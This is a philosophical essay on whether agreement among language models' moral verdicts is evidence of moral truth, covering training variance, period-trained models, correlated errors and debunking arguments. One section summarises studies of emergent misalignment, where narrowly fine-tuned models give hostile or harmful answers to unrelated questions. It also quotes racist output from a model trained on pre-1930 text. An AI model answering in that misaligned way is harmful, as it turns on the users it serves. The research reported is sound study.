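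Training runs can be almost equally good at predicting text and still give different answers. When *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) repeated the training of a model with 300 million parameters, the standard deviation of the loss was only about 0.008. The starting weights and the order of the data contributed about equally. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared individual answers as well as overall scores, using models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, each pretrained with ten seeds. Accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two of the 50 runs. But on multiple-choice science questions, agreement between seeds on individual answers was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With four equally popular options, two runs would choose the same answer about 62% of the time. All ten runs at each size used the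 same documents, so the study didn't measure the effect of training on a fresh sample of the corpus.

van der Wal and colleagues also tested for gender stereotypes, which is about as close to morality as the seed experiments come. The results varied a great deal, but they suspect that the tests were unreliable rather than that the models' biases really differed so much.

Alexander D'Amour and colleagues named this problem "underspecification" in 2020. Many models can fit the same data and training objective and score equally well on the developer's tests, and chance then determines which one the developer gets. Moral questions that divide people seem particularly prone to this. Suppose writers split evenly on whether buying factory-farmed meat is "wrong" or "fine", and one training run gives "wrong" a probability of 0.52 while another gives it 0.48. Both have the same loss, about 0.001 bits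 above the minimum. If the software always picks the more probable word, the two models give opposite answers. Post-training may then strengthen whichever answer was slightly more probable, or teach both models to survey the arguments.

### Small changes to the fine-tuning data

Changing the fine-tuning data can have a much larger effect. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure computer code without warning the user. The models then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

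*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three versions of a model, fine-tuned narrowly on medicine, finance and sport respectively. Each version answered 168 questions outside its field, eight times per question. The medical version gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial one 34.5% and the sporting one 27.3%. The paper also used ten held-out pairs of fixed answers, with one acceptable and one misaligned answer in each pair. Each version made the misaligned answer relatively more likely in nine of them.

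Each of these percentages is the share of a single model's answers, not an error rate across training runs. Under the definition of a verdict used here, a model that gives a bad answer a quarter of the time may have lost its stable judgment about cruelty without acquiring the opposite one. It is also debatable whether such training runs are nearby. No careful developer would add a whole set of harmful advice by accident, though any large collection of human replies will contain some.

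Two other studies from 2026 disagree somewhat about how orderly the effect is. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that it was broad but uneven, with some questions drawing much worse answers than others. The model's internal activity when it read a question before the narrow fine-tuning helped predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. They also varied how fast the weights changed over the course of training, and found no strong runs that fitted the narrow data equally well but behaved better in general. This suggests that pretraining and the choice of data mattered more than the details of the procedure.

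*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical and calls the effect brittle. At first, a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately. But when the researchers standardised a feature of the data without changing what the data meant, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The paper suggests that the effect may partly reflect superficial features of the data and choices about how to test for it.

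Brittleness is little comfort to someone worried about safety. If features of the data unrelated to ethics can change how a model treats people, the developer could easily have ended up with a model that behaved differently. It would be more reassuring if the tests exaggerated the change, a possibility that *An Emergent Mirage* leaves open.

### Text from other centuries and cultures

Since 2024, several groups have trained language models only on old text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) used Polish writing from before 1918. When the researchers gave their smaller model a period phrase about "the Jewish question in Galicia", it continued with a stock antisemitic figure, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. This is a single example that the researchers deliberately provoked, and the larger model continued a neutral opening with an ordinary birth notice. Still, we should expect such output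 from a model trained to predict text from that period.

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of moral verdicts, between GPT-5.5 and Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text published before 1930. Each model completed each sentence 25 times, and the sentences covered 12 contested subjects, including contraception, married women's work and same-sex relations. GPT-5.5 declined to take a side in 94 of its first 300 attempts, so the researchers restricted it to two options. The two models then took opposite sides on ten of the 12 subjects. Talkie called interracial marriage "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

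If each question has the same right answer in both periods, at least ten of the 24 verdicts are false, whichever century was closer to the truth. But the right answers to some questions may have changed. For instance, whether people should need a police permit to buy a gun might depend on how many guns there are and who has them. It is harder to see how the circumstances of 1929 could have made interracial marriage wrong.

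Ten out of 12 is also a higher rate of disagreement than we should expect on moral questions generally, because Yakura and colleagues chose contested subjects and drew a third of them from survey questions on which American opinion had moved especially far. Both models might well condemn torture for amusement, for example. The models also differ in size and post-training, so we can't attribute every disagreement to the date of the training text. Talkie isn't a dependable guide to what people thought in 1930 either. It gave the majority's answer on only five of the eight questions that came from early Gallup polls, the oldest of which date from a few years after its training text ends.

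Later text can also get into such a model. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) report in *A Language Model from 1913* that Talkie could name the American president of 1936. Scanned books carry later library stamps and catalogue notes, and post-training usually relies on examples written by living people or current models. For their own model, whose text ends in 1913, Luo and colleagues required nearly every word of each example answer to appear in the old document it came from. They tested the model's knowledge of historical events rather than its moral views, but the precaution matters for both. A model trained only on Edwardian books and then taught by modern raters to answer questions would probably acquire some modern morals.

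Asking a current model to answer as an Edwardian would is much easier than retraining, but it is a poor substitute. Underwood (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, warns that a model trained in the present may apply present-day norms however carefully researchers prompt it. Fine-tuning on period prose produced imitations that an automated judge could not tell from real period prose, though people still could.

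There is less evidence about corpora from other cultures. Yu and colleagues cite research suggesting that training mostly on English text pushes models towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and that the bias may persist in models trained on many languages. Measuring the effect properly would require training matching models on, say, Hindi and English corpora of similar size and subject matter, then comparing their verdicts on the same moral claims.

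*ProgressGym* (Yang, 2024) treats changes in values over the centuries as something a model could learn from. It provides 18 models covering nine centuries of text, along with tasks that require algorithms to follow past changes in values and predict the next ones. A model trained to continue the trend might condemn a practice that most people still accept, as the early opponents of slavery did. But the same training would also lead it to continue a trend towards cruelty, so its developer would have to judge which past changes were progress.

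## Whether agreement between separately built models is evidence of moral truth

Repeating one training recipe cannot show that a model's verdicts are true, because every run learns from the same text. Agreement between models built by rival companies might seem to be stronger evidence. In the blog post *Why I am Optimistic About AI*, the anonymous writer mmm2099 argues that if morality were arbitrary, a system with no culture and no evolutionary past would not arrive at our moral intuitions. The writer treats biology, culture and computation as three independent processes, and complains that describing how each one works doesn't explain why they all lead to the same morality.

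Michael Huemer had already made an argument of this kind about people. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), he argues that the best explanation for the spread of liberal values over human history is that liberalism is objectively correct. Critics explain the spread without mentioning moral truth, replying that many people gain from liberal rules, and that prosperous societies suppress violence better and make it easier to sympathise with strangers.

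Agreement between different methods can be good evidence in science. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin compared estimates of the number of molecules in a fixed quantity of matter, drawn from the jittering of tiny particles in water, the blue of the sky and radioactivity. The estimates roughly agreed, which would be hard to understand if there were no molecules. Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a different case, in which someone buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that a story in it is true. The extra copies add no evidence because they all repeat the same report.

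For the models' agreement to resemble Perrin's, their verdicts would have to come from independent sources. Any rival explanation would have to make the agreement less likely than moral truth does. The models would also have to agree on more than their sources did, for instance on cases nobody had written about.

### A worked example

Let *T* be the hypothesis that the models track moral truth, meaning that they reach true verdicts reliably and not by luck. Let *S* be the hypothesis that they only share text and similar post-training. Bayes' theorem gives:

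P(*T* given agreement) / P(*S* given agreement) = [P(*T*) / P(*S*)] × [P(agreement given *T*) / P(agreement given *S*)]

Suppose we start at even odds between *T* and *S*, and agreement has probability 0.95 if *T* is true and 0.90 if *S* is true. Agreement then raises the odds on *T* from 1 to 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so the probability of *T* rises from 0.50 to about 0.51. Agreement is weak evidence for *T* here because it would be nearly as likely if the models were only copying similar text.

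Disagreement would be stronger evidence than agreement. With the same figures, the probability of disagreement is 0.05 if *T* is true and 0.10 if *S* is true, so observing it would lower the probability of *T* to 0.33.

Checking many claims supports *T* over *S* little more than checking a few does. If each of 100 agreements multiplied the odds by 1.056, *T* would end up more than 200 times as likely as *S*, but the later agreements barely change the odds. Once the models have agreed about theft, lying and assault, we should expect them to agree about torture too if *S* is true, because the same text covers all of these.

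A different experiment could change them much more. The figures below are invented, but they show what would matter.

| Set-up | P(agreement given *T*) | P(agreement given *S*) | Probability of *T* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping text and similar post-training | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| No shared documents, but the writers' societies were in contact | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| No shared documents, little contact, and separate raters | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
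| As in the previous row, and both models reject what most of their text accepts | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.89 |

An example for the last row would be two models, one trained on Chinese writing from before 1500 and the other on Latin writing from the same period. If both condemned slavery, although most of their text took it for granted, copying would be a poor explanation. The agreement would also be fairly unlikely on *T*, but the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities.

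Even then, the writers would all be human. People everywhere dislike pain and care about their children, so *S* would predict agreement on a claim like "torturing someone for amusement is wrong" even between corpora with no historical connection. To avoid this, a developer would need text written by creatures with a different evolutionary history, such as Darwin's imaginary hive-bees.

### How much current models agree

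Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, ran an early survey of 28 models. They used 687 scenarios with an obvious answer, such as whether to slow down for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother who asks to die. Most models gave the commonsense answer in the obvious cases and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. But some had clear preferences even in the ambiguous cases, and the closed-source models tended to agree with one another, especially GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2.

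Agreement about the pedestrian is what *S* predicts. Agreement about the ambiguous cases is more interesting, because common sense doesn't settle them, but it may have arisen only because the companies favoured similar answers in post-training.

A model's country of origin seemed to matter in another early study. *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gave four models 472 moral choices in Chinese. ChatGPT and Gemini leaned towards individualist principles, and the Chinese models Ernie and ChatGLM towards collectivist ones. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and a different test, and found almost no difference between five American and five Chinese models. It turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 multiple-choice questions, in which each option served a different value,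 such as security or benevolence, and compared how often each model chose each of ten values. These profiles correlated at 0.99 or higher for every pair of models, but at between −0.79 and 0.98 for pairs of people.

This contrast is less striking than it looks. Each model's profile averages its answers to thousands of questions, so two models could have the same profile and still disagree about particular cases. Each person answered only about 110 questions, which makes the human profiles noisier. The models' average profile also correlated at 0.99 with the average human profile. A model that has learned from millions of writers may resemble a large group of people more than it resembles any one person, and two large groups would also resemble each other.

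In the ethics benchmark that Machidon and colleagues used, the three commercial models agreed with one another's verdicts on individual cases 91.2% of the time, slightly more often than the human annotators did. *Analyzing Moral Foundation Priorities in Large Language Models with a Multi-Framework Approach* (Coleman, 2025) reports "striking patterns of convergence" among six leading models, all of which gave high priority to care. However, *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found systematic differences between companies' models in how much weight they gave to different moral concerns. These findings are compatible, since models can all give care high priority while weighting it differently.

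Some of the agreement seems to go beyond the training text. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents. The models clustered tightly at the edge of the range of human values, the closed-source ones most tightly. Models that simply reproduced what people write should show more of the variety found among people. Zhang, Chen and colleagues attribute the clustering to alignment practices that make models stable and controllable. This seems likelier than the explanation a realist could offer, that the models have all converged on moral truths most people miss. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) likewise attributes the similarity of models' outputs to overlapping web text, similar training objectives and overlapping alignment procedures.

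Claims that models all give the same answers need a suitable comparison. A 2025 study reported that 25 models' metaphors about time fell into just two clusters, and called the wider pattern an "Artificial Hivemind". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, but many rarer metaphors also appeared, including pickpockets and glaciers. They also point out that the original study compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to be less alike. The effect was smaller under a stricter comparison, and neither study collected human answers.

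### Shared mistakes

Two models that are usually right will usually agree even if they are independent, so their mistakes are a better test of independence. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

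These shared errors limit what we can learn by polling models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a group of models is worth:

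effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In one experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged which reply was better in 400 pairs. Each model was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but ρ was 0.56, so the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, ρ was 0.60. The experiment did not identify the cause of the correlation. Adding five weaker, open-weight models to a group of six frontier models doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8 on the first set of pairs. Someone looking for independent moral opinions might therefore learn more from a mixed group than from the most capable models alone.

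On the safety pairs, a model's answer counts as an error whenever it differs from the annotators' answer. If the annotators were wrong about a moral question and the models were all right, the calculation would still count the models' answers as correlated errors.

Even fully independent models would help only if each were fairly reliable to begin with. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, consider *K* independent advisers who answer a yes-or-no question, each with probability *p* of being right. If they all agree, they are right with probability

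1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*K*)

When three advisers agree, they are right 93% of the time if each is right 70% of the time, but only 7% of the time if each is right 30% of the time. So to treat agreement between models as evidence of moral truth, we must already think each model is more likely to be right than wrong, which is part of what the realist must explain to meet the reliability challenge. Sasahara and colleagues add that when advisers make similar mistakes, they can be unanimously wrong more often than these calculations imply.

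### Similar internal representations

Models may also resemble one another internally. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) argues that neural networks represent things in increasingly similar ways as they grow, whether they learn from pictures or text. It suggests that this happens because they are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. A realist might hope that this model includes moral reality.

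Researchers disagree about how much convergence there is. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that common measures of similarity give larger networks higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. After correcting for this, most of the apparent overall convergence disappeared, although networks still tended to represent the same items as close neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replies that the method of correction may have removed the overall convergence, and considers the question open.

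Some of the similarity comes from the models' shared architecture, not from learning about the world. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models with random weights scored 0.864 on a standard similarity measure, while trained ones scored 0.612.

Moral verdicts also seem to depend on similar internal mechanisms in different models. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) found the same internal pathway in 14 models from three families, before and after they learned to follow instructions. But the models used this pathway for every judgment of good or bad tested, including non-moral ones. Removing the parts specific to morality lowered the moral verdicts by only a few per cent, and only in some models.

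Even strong evidence for the Platonic hypothesis would not help a non-naturalist much. Networks trained on photographs and networks trained on sentences could represent chairs similarly because chairs affect both what cameras record and what people write. If moral facts are inert, they affect neither, so they could not explain why separately built models agree about morality.

### Why a shared source might still be right

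A realist can reply that sharing a source doesn't make the models wrong. Two students who learn from the same accurate textbook will agree, and both will be right. She can add that the same worry applies to agreement among people, since separate societies have similar needs and brains and have traded goods and ideas for thousands of years. If shared causes mean that the models' agreement isn't evidence, then human agreement doesn't seem to be evidence either.

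The textbook example shows that *S* is compatible with the verdicts being true, but the students' agreement isn't evidence that the textbook is accurate. For that, we would look at how its author checked the facts. Similarly, the models' agreement shows that they learned from similar people, and any evidence of moral truth would have to come from how those people formed their opinions. The output of computation depends on text that biology and culture had already shaped, so computation is not the third independent process that mmm2099 supposes it to be. Agreement between societies that had little contact would be better evidence than agreement between chatbots, and training chatbots on those societies' writings adds very little to it.

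Causally inert moral facts make no difference to training, which weakens the argument further. Once we know the text, the ratings and the training procedures, agreement is equally probable on *T* and *S*, so the probability of *T* stays at exactly 0.50. The worked example raised it to 0.51, which is slightly too favorable to the realist.

The same difficulty affects *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*. Molecules explained the agreement Perrin found because they pushed particles about and scattered sunlight. A naturalist who thinks wrongness has effects can explain moral agreement in a similar way. A non-naturalist who thinks moral facts have no effects needs some non-causal connection between those facts and human opinion before she can use moral truth to explain why people agree, and polling more models will not provide one.

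## Whether stable true belief is enough without a connection to the facts

A non-naturalist could also deny that her moral beliefs need any connection with the moral facts. If basic moral truths could not have been different, and she could not easily have believed anything else, then she could not easily have been wrong about them. She may think this is all we can ask of a belief. Philosophers call this a minimalist response, and its main support is Clarke-Doane's principle of modal security.

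### The principle and its revisions

The critic starts from the claim that moral facts explain none of our moral beliefs. Korman and Locke (2023) call this claim Moral Disconnect in *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking*, and non-naturalists who think moral facts are inert usually accept it. The critic adds that learning that this is true undercuts our moral beliefs. Any such argument has to pass a test called modal security, whose wording has changed several times.

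- In the 2015 version, information cannot undercut our beliefs about a subject unless it gives us some reason to believe that they are not both safe and sensitive.
- In the 2016 version, information that undercuts all our beliefs of some kind must do so *by* giving us reason to doubt that they are both safe and sensitive.
- By 2017, Clarke-Doane was asking for a *direct* reason to doubt this.
- The joint paper by Clarke-Doane and Baras applies the principle to single beliefs. In its final form, evidence undercuts a belief only if it gives direct reason to doubt that the belief is safe or sensitive, or if it undercuts the further belief that the first one is safe and sensitive.

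The last clause deals with cases like this one. Abe tells you that worms are insects, and you trust him only because Ben vouches for him. Then Cas tells you that Ben is unreliable. Learning that Abe makes things up would have given you a direct reason to doubt that your belief is safe. What Cas tells you doesn't do that, but it removes your only reason to trust Abe, so your belief has lost its support.

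Clarke-Doane and Baras give two reasons for accepting the principle. First, evidence that undercuts a belief must show that the belief lacks some important feature, and safety and sensitivity are among the most important. Second, the principle fits typical cases. If you learn that a pill made you believe something but could just as easily have made you believe the opposite, you have reason to think your belief is unsafe. Korman and Locke point out that neither reason shows that safety and sensitivity are the only features that matter.

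Moral Disconnect seems to fail the test because it gives us no reason to think that basic moral truths, or our beliefs about them, could easily have been different. So if modal security is true, learning Moral Disconnect does not undercut those beliefs.

### Stuck computers and useful genes

To refute modal security, a critic needs a case in which evidence undercuts a belief without giving any reason to doubt that it is safe or sensitive. Clarke-Doane and Baras consider Morris, a student who gives up his moral beliefs after reading Richard Joyce's *The Evolution of Morality*. If Joyce convinces him that those beliefs are insensitive, Morris has a reason, perhaps a misleading one, to doubt their sensitivity, so the case is not a counterexample. If Joyce instead convinces him that modal security is false, they think Morris has made a mistake, like a student who reads Descartes and stops believing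 that he has hands. This reply assumes that asking for more than safety and sensitivity is as misguided as asking for certainty, which the critic would deny.

Cases about prime numbers are harder to dismiss. Jan uses a computer to find out which numbers are prime, then learns that it has been stuck on "prime" for the last ten numbers he entered, all of which happened to be prime. This plainly undercuts his beliefs about them. Yet those numbers are necessarily prime, and the stuck machine could not easily have given a different answer. Clarke-Doane and Baras reply that Jan could easily have entered a number that wasn't prime and believed the machine's answer that it was. Since safety also covers similar questions, he has learned that his beliefs are unsafe.

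Aya's case rules out this response. In every possible world, she consults the same kind of computer and gets the same correct answers. She then learns that the computer has been generating numbers at random. Clarke-Doane and Baras reply that we could describe her method as trusting a random number generator to answer mathematical questions, which in general easily leads to error. They also doubt that the case makes sense, because a machine that outputs only primes in every possible world is not a random number generator. They think all such cases face a dilemma. If the worlds in which the person is wrong are remote, it is hard to see why she should care about them, and if they are close, her belief is unsafe.

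Christopher Noonan argues that they cannot dismiss every such case as incoherent, because their own defence of moral beliefs commits them to coherent and fairly simple examples. According to that defence, basic moral beliefs are necessary truths that we could not easily have failed to believe.

Suppose a gene spread through the human population because it protects people from malaria. As a side effect, it makes everyone feel certain that a particular forty-digit number is prime, although nobody has any feeling about other large numbers. The number is in fact prime, but biologists discover the gene before anyone can check by calculation. People could not easily have lacked this conviction, and it could not have been false. Still, the discovery seems to leave them with no reason to trust it, since the fact that the number is prime had nothing to do with why they believed it.

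A defender of modal security could describe the method behind the belief as trusting any conviction that comes along with a useful gene. That method could easily lead to error, so the discovery would give reason to think the belief is unsafe. But if evolutionary accounts of morality are right, our basic moral beliefs also come from dispositions that spread because they were useful, so the same problem arises for them. Clarke-Doane and Baras accept that our moral beliefs will always be unsafe on some descriptions of our method and safe on others. They insist only that Moral Disconnect by itself gives no reason for doubt on any description. This is difficult to accept in the gene case, because the missing connection seems to be what matters, however we describe the method.

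### Whether the critic can accept the principle

Korman and Locke argue that the most plausible version of modal security doesn't block the critic. On this version, evidence undercuts a belief only if it leaves the person unjustified in thinking that the belief is secure, meaning both safe and sensitive. Suppose Dan believes that promises create obligations. To justify thinking that this belief is safe, he would have to reason, roughly, that promises create obligations in every nearby world and that evolution would have led him to believe so in all of them, so he could not easily have been wrong.

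The first step is itself a moral belief. If Moral Disconnect undercuts Dan's moral beliefs, it undercuts this one too, which removes his reason for thinking he is safe from error. Korman and Locke write that "defeat trickles up". The critic can therefore accept the principle and still say that Moral Disconnect undercuts moral beliefs.

A defender could demand evidence that the belief is *not* secure, which Moral Disconnect doesn't provide. But Cas's remark about Ben plainly undercuts the belief about worms without providing such evidence. Clarke-Doane and Baras added a clause for such cases, but it allows the critic to renew her objection by saying that Moral Disconnect undercuts Dan's belief that his belief is secure.

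Korman and Locke also consider some repairs. One requires the evidence to count against some belief in a series that begins with the belief that Dan's belief is secure, continues with the belief that this second belief is secure, and so on. But most people have no such beliefs, and Cas's remark would undercut their belief about worms anyway. Another requires the evidence to cast doubt on security directly, rather than by casting doubt on something else first. Suppose you learn that someone who knew nothing about worms bribed Abe to tell you they were insects. This gives you reason to doubt your belief only because it gives you reason to doubt that Abe was sincere, so the repair would wrongly let you keep your belief.

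The argument about Dan assumes, as the critic does, that Moral Disconnect undercuts moral beliefs, and shows only that modal security is compatible with that assumption. A realist who sees no reason to accept the assumption can keep her moral beliefs and her confidence that they are safe, but she can't use modal security to prove the critic wrong. The critic still needs an argument for the assumption.

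### Knowledge as an achievement

In *Debunking, Epistemic Achievement, and Undermining Defeat*, Klenk (2022) looks for such an argument in the theory that knowledge is a kind of achievement. An archer deserves credit for hitting the target only if she hit it through skill. The theory holds that, similarly, a person knows something only if her own cognitive abilities contributed enough to her being right.

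Klenk imagines Princess Estrella, who believes everything in her green book because she loves the colour green. Her father has decreed that only true mathematical statements may appear in it, and his mathematicians never make mistakes. He would do the same for any other book she liked. Her beliefs are necessarily true, so they are trivially sensitive, and her father's precautions make them safe. But she doesn't know any of the mathematics, because she deserves no credit for being right. Klenk adds that learning that a belief isn't knowledge undercuts it. If evolution guaranteed that we would believe certain necessary moral truths, and our own abilities contributed little, learning this would undercut our beliefs without showing that they are unsafe or insensitive. He leaves open whether our abilities did contribute little.

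If Estrella finds out about the decree, however, she gains an excellent reason to believe what is in the book. The mathematicians wrote the statements down because they were true, so the facts help explain her beliefs, even though she can take no credit for that. The case may show that a safe and sensitive belief can fall short of knowledge, but learning where her beliefs came from doesn't undercut them.

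We also probably don't have to give up every belief that falls short of knowledge. Klenk notes that a realist could give up the claim to know that suffering is bad and still believe that it is. Klenk thinks it is irrational to believe something while admitting that you don't know whether it is true. But a farmer can reasonably believe that it will rain tomorrow while admitting that he doesn't know.

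### Matching charges

Bhogal, in *Explanationism vs Modalism in Debunking (and Theory Choice)*, thinks that arguments about particular beliefs have reached a standoff. Your belief that there is a computer in front of you is safe and sensitive, and the computer also helps to explain it, so modalists and explanationists can each accuse the other of mistaking a sign of what matters for the thing itself. He therefore asks which theories we should accept, rather than which beliefs people can justifiably keep.

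A proton and an electron have charges of exactly the same size but opposite sign. A theory could have one basic law for the proton's charge and another for the electron's, with nothing connecting them. On this theory, the sizes could not easily have differed, because the laws of nature would have had to be different. If particles have their charges essentially, as many philosophers think, the match also trivially passes a version of the sensitivity test. Yet the unexplained match would count against the theory. Physicists treat a similar match between quantities that contribute to the mass of the Higgs boson as a reason to look for new physics, although both quantities plausibly follow from laws.

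Bhogal concludes that a non-naturalist has reason to give up either her theory or the claim that moral beliefs match the moral truths, however stable the match is. The example is also a problem for Baras's suggestion that we can explain the match by explaining our moral beliefs and adding that the moral truths are necessary. The two separate laws guarantee that the charges match, but the match still looks like a coincidence.

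The comparison is imperfect because physicists can measure the two charges separately, which nobody can do with moral beliefs and moral truths. Bhogal also allows that a modal theorist might build a reply on the fact that our moral beliefs, unlike the charges, are contingent, though he doesn't see how it would go. He takes no position on whether someone can still be justified in believing that killing people for fun is wrong. His argument gives us a reason to reject non-naturalism that may be powerful but isn't conclusive.

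### What counts as a connection

Critics who think the missing connection is what matters are called explanationists. Their principle, simply stated, is that if you learn that the fact that *p* neither explains your belief that *p* nor results from it, this undercuts the belief, however safe or sensitive it is. The principle gives the right answer about Jan and about the gene.

However, like the causal theory of knowledge, this view gives the wrong answer for beliefs about the future. The fact that water will boil in five minutes can't explain your belief now that it will boil, but the flame under the pan explains both. An explanationist therefore has to say that a belief loses its support when we learn that neither the belief nor the fact explains the other and that nothing suitably explains both.

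It is harder to say what connects inductive beliefs to the facts. If you have seen many black ravens and expect the next one to be black, the genetics of ravens may explain both your expectation and the next raven's colour. But some philosophers think that the most basic laws of nature only summarise what happens. If so, it is less clear what could explain both past and future cases. Someone with one ticket in a lottery of a million can also reasonably believe that it will lose. The number of tickets explains her belief but probably does not explain the loss, since her ticket could also win in a lottery of that size. Her belief would still seem reasonable if she accepted that nothing explained both it and the loss.

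The word "suitably" also needs explaining. A falling slate might hit a man on the head and leave him with the delusion that a slate has fallen. His belief is connected to the fact, but the connection doesn't support it. Clarke-Doane and Baras raise a related problem about logic. If a belief counts as connected to a fact whenever the explanation of the belief implies that fact, then every belief in a logical truth counts, because everything implies a logical truth. Your belief would count even if you took it from an authority who had decided the matter by flipping a coin. An explanationist might reply that a suitable connection is one that would lead to true beliefs in a range of similar situations, but that comes close to requiring safety. Lutz's "becausal" condition avoids this by requiring a direct explanation, but it also rules out non-inferential knowledge of inert moral facts.

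Klenk objects that if moral beliefs need a connection to the facts to be justified, they were never justified, so new information has no justification to undercut. An explanationist can answer that a person may reasonably trust her convictions until she learns that they have no such connection.

Clarke-Doane and Baras think our intuitions about connection come from ordinary cases. If you hallucinate a glass of water, your belief that it is there isn't explained by any water, and this matters because hallucination is an unreliable way to find out about water. They add that a safe and sensitive belief with no connection to the facts is better than a connected belief that is neither safe nor sensitive. Most people would probably agree, but that doesn't show that a connection adds nothing to a belief that is already safe and sensitive.

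### Rosie and the envelope

Joe Carlsmith describes a robot called Rosie, whose only goal is to make her world as good as possible by a standard written inside a sealed envelope. She wakes up in a computer simulation, and Eccentric Ed, who created the simulation, explains her situation. The envelope is on his desk, outside the simulation. Nobody has ever opened it or knows what process determined its contents. Ed chose Rosie's desires and her intuitions about the envelope by calling Angela Merkel and asking what reminded her of apple pie. Merkel associates apple pie with helium, so Rosie feels that she should fill her world with simulated helium. After a hundred simulated years, Ed will take her out, open the envelope and tell her how well she did.

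Carlsmith thinks Rosie has no idea what the envelope says, because Merkel's associations are not evidence about its contents. Making her intuitions more consistent would only make her enthusiasm for helium more consistent. He thinks non-naturalism puts us in the same position, with evolution and culture in place of Ed's telephone call.

Carlsmith then makes Rosie's situation more stable. Suppose first that the envelope's contents could not have been different. The billionth digit of pi could not have been different either, but if Rosie feels that it is 9 only because Merkel associates 9 with apple pie, she has no reason to trust the feeling. Now suppose instead that Rosie's attitudes could not easily have been different, perhaps because the simulation works only if she favours helium. Carlsmith thinks this only makes her predicament more robust. Finally, suppose both are fixed and the envelope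 does favour helium. He thinks Rosie is still right by luck and still shouldn't expect to be right. She could expect to be right if a single dart throw had settled both the envelope's contents and Merkel's associations, but here they have no such common cause.

A defender of modal security can agree with much of this. Rosie's belief is unsafe when only the contents are fixed, because Merkel could easily have thought of cinnamon. It is insensitive when only Rosie's attitudes are fixed, because she would have believed in helium even if the envelope had said oxygen. The two sides disagree only about the case where the contents and Rosie's attitudes are both fixed and she is right.

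Even then, Bayes' theorem supports Carlsmith. Once Rosie has heard Ed's story, her intuitions raise the odds on helium only if she was more likely to have them when the envelope's contents support helium than when they don't. If Merkel had a one in a thousand chance of saying "helium" whatever the envelope contained, the ratio of the two probabilities is 0.001/0.001, which is 1. If Rosie was bound to favour helium, the ratio is 1/1, which is also 1. In both cases, her intuitions don't change the odds. It doesn't help that the contents are necessary, because Rosie still doesn't know what they are. The final version looks better for her only because Carlsmith tells readers something Rosie doesn't know, that the envelope's contents support helium.

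She could insist that helium was very likely from the start. Carlsmith allows that her intuitions may have given her some reason for this before she met Ed, but he thinks Ed's story removes it, and says he would rather bet against her than argue. His response seems right for an envelope, which could contain almost anything.

The moral case is less clear, because nobody has an agreed list of things that might have been bad instead of suffering, or a way to assign probabilities to them. A realist may also say that her belief is unlike a hunch about a hidden document, since anyone who thinks about what suffering is like can see that it is bad. If she is right, she has an advantage over Rosie, but her defence now relies on a claim to insight into moral truth and no longer on the stability of her belief.

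### A model that never changes its verdict

Suppose a developer trains 100 models that differ only in their random seeds, and all of them judge that torturing someone for amusement is wrong. If that judgment is necessarily true, a modal theorist can say that every run got it right. Learning that the moral facts made no difference to the gradients gives her no reason to think that the training process could easily have produced a false verdict. She would have to reconsider if factory farming counted as a similar question and the same models split 70–30 on it.

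An explanationist would compare the 100 runs to calling Merkel 100 times and getting the answer "helium" each time. The runs show that the verdict doesn't depend on the seed, but they don't connect the verdict to the fact that torture is wrong.

The disagreement hardly matters for torture, which users already have their own reasons to think wrong, but it matters more for questions on which they have no opinion. Suppose all 100 models judge that it is wrong to delete the only copy of a digital mind that has asked to be deleted. Does knowing that the models agree give a user any reason to believe them?

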